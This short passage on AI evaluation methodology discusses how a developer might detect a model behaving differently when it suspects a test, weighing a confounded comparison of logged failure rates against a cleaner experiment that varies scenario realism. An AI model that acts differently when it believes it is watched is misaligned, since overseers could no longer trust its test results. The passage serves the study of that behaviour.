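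The developer can compare failure rates in logged attempts with and without signs of suspicion. That comparison may mislead, because the scenarios that look most like tests may also make the harmful option most tempting. A better experiment would present the same tasks in more and less realistic settings and measure how much the failure rate changes.
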